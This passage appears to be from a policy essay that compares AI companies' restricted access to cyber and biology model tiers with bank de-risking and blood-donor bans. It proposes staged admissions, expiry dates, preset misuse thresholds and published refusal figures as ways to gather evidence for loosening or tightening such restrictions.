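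After consulting more than three dozen organizations, the U.S. Treasury (2023) concluded that the main reason for de-risking was profitability, which compliance costs affect. According to Thomson Reuters, the Treasury also cited damage to a bank's reputation and uncertainty about what regulators expect. The law firm Davis Polk complains that the Treasury played down the government's own part in de-risking. Both explanations can be true, because governments set many of the duties and fines that make a customer unprofitable.

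UK firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime concerns in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 in 2016/17, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. These totals include real fraudsters and don't show how many customers lost an account because of the class they belonged to. The FCA does not routinely count all the accounts that banks close. In 2023 it was especially worried about basic accounts, which exist for people who can't get an ordinary one. Banks had declined up to 35.7 percent of applications for them, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*.

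AI companies face some of the same incentives as banks. A freelancer on a monthly plan brings in little money, and a careful review of her work could cost more than she pays. Simple identity checks cost under $2 per person by Wybitul's estimate, but they don't establish a user's purpose. The penalty for a mistake is also less predictable than it is for a bank. In June, Anthropic could have faced criminal charges for serving a single foreigner.

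Unlike a bank, an AI company wants skilled users to find flaws and recommend its product. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can also keep using its general models, while a customer who loses a bank account may have trouble getting paid. De-risking in AI would therefore probably mean closing the higher tiers to certain kinds of applicant, as OpenAI did when it limited Daybreak Red mainly to organizations. OpenAI may have been avoiding the expense of reviewing individuals, or it may have found that individuals posed a greater risk as its models improved. Outsiders would need figures on refusals and misuse to tell which.

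### People who were never admitted leave no record

Even the company may not have those figures. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants come from an excluded country. Because the country rule denies them all access, the company would record no misuse by them whether six were dangerous or none were. Supporters who say the rule is working and critics who say it is pointless can therefore cite the same records.

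This is an *evidence trap*, because the restriction prevents the company from collecting the evidence that could end it. The trap can also make an excluded group look worse than it is. The only members who leave a record are those who got around the rule, and they may have little in common with those who obeyed it. An example is the French donors who gave blood despite the ban and then tested positive for HIV.

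Without a record of how excluded people behave, planners have to assume that they resemble everyone else. Australia had its own rule against blood donation by people who had spent six months or more in the UK, and modellers estimated the effects of ending it. NHMRC's *Impact case study expanding blood donations* gives the predicted risk of transmitting vCJD as 1 in 1.45 billion. The modellers also expected almost 58,000 additional donations a year, assuming that newly eligible people would give blood as often as others. Lifeblood's *Removal of UK-donor deferral for variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* reports almost 68,000 additional donations in the first six months, more than twice the predicted rate. Many of those who came forward had been regular donors before the rule stopped them. Others may have spent less than six months in the UK and stayed away because they weren't sure they were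 eligible.

Britain could still gather evidence about the risk because it could not refuse every blood donor who had lived in Britain. Its patients kept receiving blood from people whom other countries excluded, and tracing those patients gave the FDA much of its evidence. AI companies could learn from each other in a similar way. OpenAI serves users in Afghanistan and Anthropic does not, so OpenAI should know something about how often users there misuse a model, which Anthropic can't learn from its own records.

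### Four ways to get the evidence

Studies that enroll excluded people can collect evidence before a rule changes. The ADVANCE study questioned and tested sexually active gay and bisexual men without giving their blood to patients. An AI company could likewise let freelancers use a restricted model on practice systems that contain nothing real. It would learn what they need, how often the filters interrupt them and whether they can document their work. It would learn much less about attackers, because they would behave well until the study was over, whereas an infected donor can't hide the virus from a laboratory.

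*Small staged admissions* produce better evidence because they expose real systems to some risk. Wybitul suggests using partial rollouts to measure how verification affects users, then adjusting how strict it is. The company should choose at random among applicants it would normally refuse, since admitting only the most reassuring ones would reveal little about the rest. If it admits 1,000 people and finds no misuse, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. But to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to admit about 30,000 people, find no misuse, and be confident it hadn't missed any. Staged admission is therefore a good way to study fraud or routine hacking, but not bioweapons.

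Anthropic already stages access by type of product. Besides client work, it now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that customers can prompt. The order makes sense, but Anthropic's description of the program doesn't include the conditions for opening the next stage.

If a restriction has an *expiry date*, whoever wants to keep it has to justify it again when that date arrives. Under an open-ended restriction, the people excluded must show that it is unnecessary, even though they have no record to use as evidence. The United States barred former UK residents from giving blood for almost 23 years. Had the rule expired every five years, the FDA would have had to defend it in 2004, which would have been easy given the first reports of transmission by blood, and again in 2009, 2014 and 2019, which would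 have been steadily harder. Expiry dates suit restrictions adopted in a hurry, like the June order on Anthropic's models, where members of Congress had to ask what would justify lifting it. The danger is that officials renew a rule out of habit, or let it lapse because nobody prepared the case for keeping it.

The last option is *monitoring with thresholds fixed in advance*. Suppose a company admits 2,000 freelancers whom it used to refuse. It normally confirms four cases of misuse a year among every 2,000 approved users, and it announces that it will suspend the change if it confirms ten or more among the freelancers in the first year. If the freelancers misuse their access no more often than existing users, the chance of reaching ten is less than 1 percent. If they misuse it three times as often, the chance is 76 percent. If they misuse it twice as often, the chance is only 28 percent,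 so the company would probably miss the difference in the first year and should keep counting.

The company also needs a threshold for loosening, such as opening the next tier after two years with fewer than ten cases in total. Otherwise, the rule can only get tighter. Announcing both figures early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, or to treat one alarming case as proof that the change has failed. Blood services did something similar when they began monitoring infections before changing their rules.

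Anthropic's capability thresholds for biological weapons come closest to this among the AI measures described so far, but they concern what a model can do rather than how the people with access to it behave.

### What has Anthropic published about its decisions?

Anthropic's description of its cyber program doesn't include the number of applications, refusals, appeals or cases of misuse by approved users. OpenAI's April announcement gives the approximate size of its program, thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but not how many people were refused or how many of those admitted did harm.

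Outsiders could check much of a screening program if the company published four figures. The numbers of applications and refusals, by country and type of employer, would show whether the program was turning into de-risking. The share of refused applicants who succeed on a second attempt would give a rough minimum for the share who were wrongly refused. Anthropic should be able to calculate this easily, because it lets people reapply. Confirmed misuse per 1,000 approved users would show whether the screening was too loose. That figure would need to be published with an estimate of how much of the misuse the company detects, because poor monitoring would otherwise make a program look better than it is.

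Attackers can learn much less from a count of refusals by type of employer than from the reason for an individual refusal. Companies that still worry about helping attackers could delay publishing the count by a few months.

### When to tighten and when to loosen

A company could write down the reason for each restriction and, next to it, the evidence that would change its mind:

| Reason for the restriction | Evidence for loosening | Evidence for keeping or tightening |
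|---|---|---|
| No reliable check | Invented impostors fail the check about as often as the company required in advance | Impostors learn to pass |
| Little legitimate use | Many known professionals need the capability | Approved users hardly touch it |
| No time to build a review | The review process now works | A new flaw bypasses the process |
| Irreversible harm | Trials find little uplift, or later safeguards improve | Trials find substantial uplift |
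| Attackers can't get the capability elsewhere | An open-weight model does the same dangerous tasks equally well | A new model far exceeds anything people can download |

Better models are mainly a reason to spend more on screening. The usual argument for tightening access as models improve is that if a new model doubles the harm an admitted attacker can do, a company has to admit half as many attackers to keep the total risk the same. But Wybitul points out that a model's value to professionals grows along with the risk. In the earlier example, doubling both the harm and the value would leave the cost of screening at $1 million, so it would be smaller relative to both. Better models justify a ban when the potential harm grows much faster than the legitimate value, as it might if a model could suddenly help an amateur make a new pathogen.

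Companies also have to consider which mistakes they can undo. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) would allow full public release only for tools with a very low potential for misuse, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. It would accept looser checks on users if the developer runs the model on its own servers. A developer unsure about a new biology tool could therefore give more people access to a hosted version and decide later whether to release it for download.

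The same fact supports loosening the restriction once somebody else has released a comparable open model. An attacker can then download that model, so refusing the capability to a security researcher protects few people. It may even help attackers by hindering defenders, as happened at Hugging Face. But the restriction is pointless only if the open model matches the restricted one on the dangerous tasks themselves, not just on a general benchmark. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in June, when it gave other models the same vulnerabilities to find.

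An open-weight model may also be harder to use than a hosted one. Large models need expensive hardware, and some criminals will choose a hosted service even if it is only slightly more convenient. That can help investigators, because the service keeps logs that wouldn't exist if the criminal had downloaded a model. When open models catch up, a company could therefore stop asking for certificates and client references but keep the identity check and the monitoring. A freelancer would get access in minutes, and a criminal who used the service would leave a record under a verified name.
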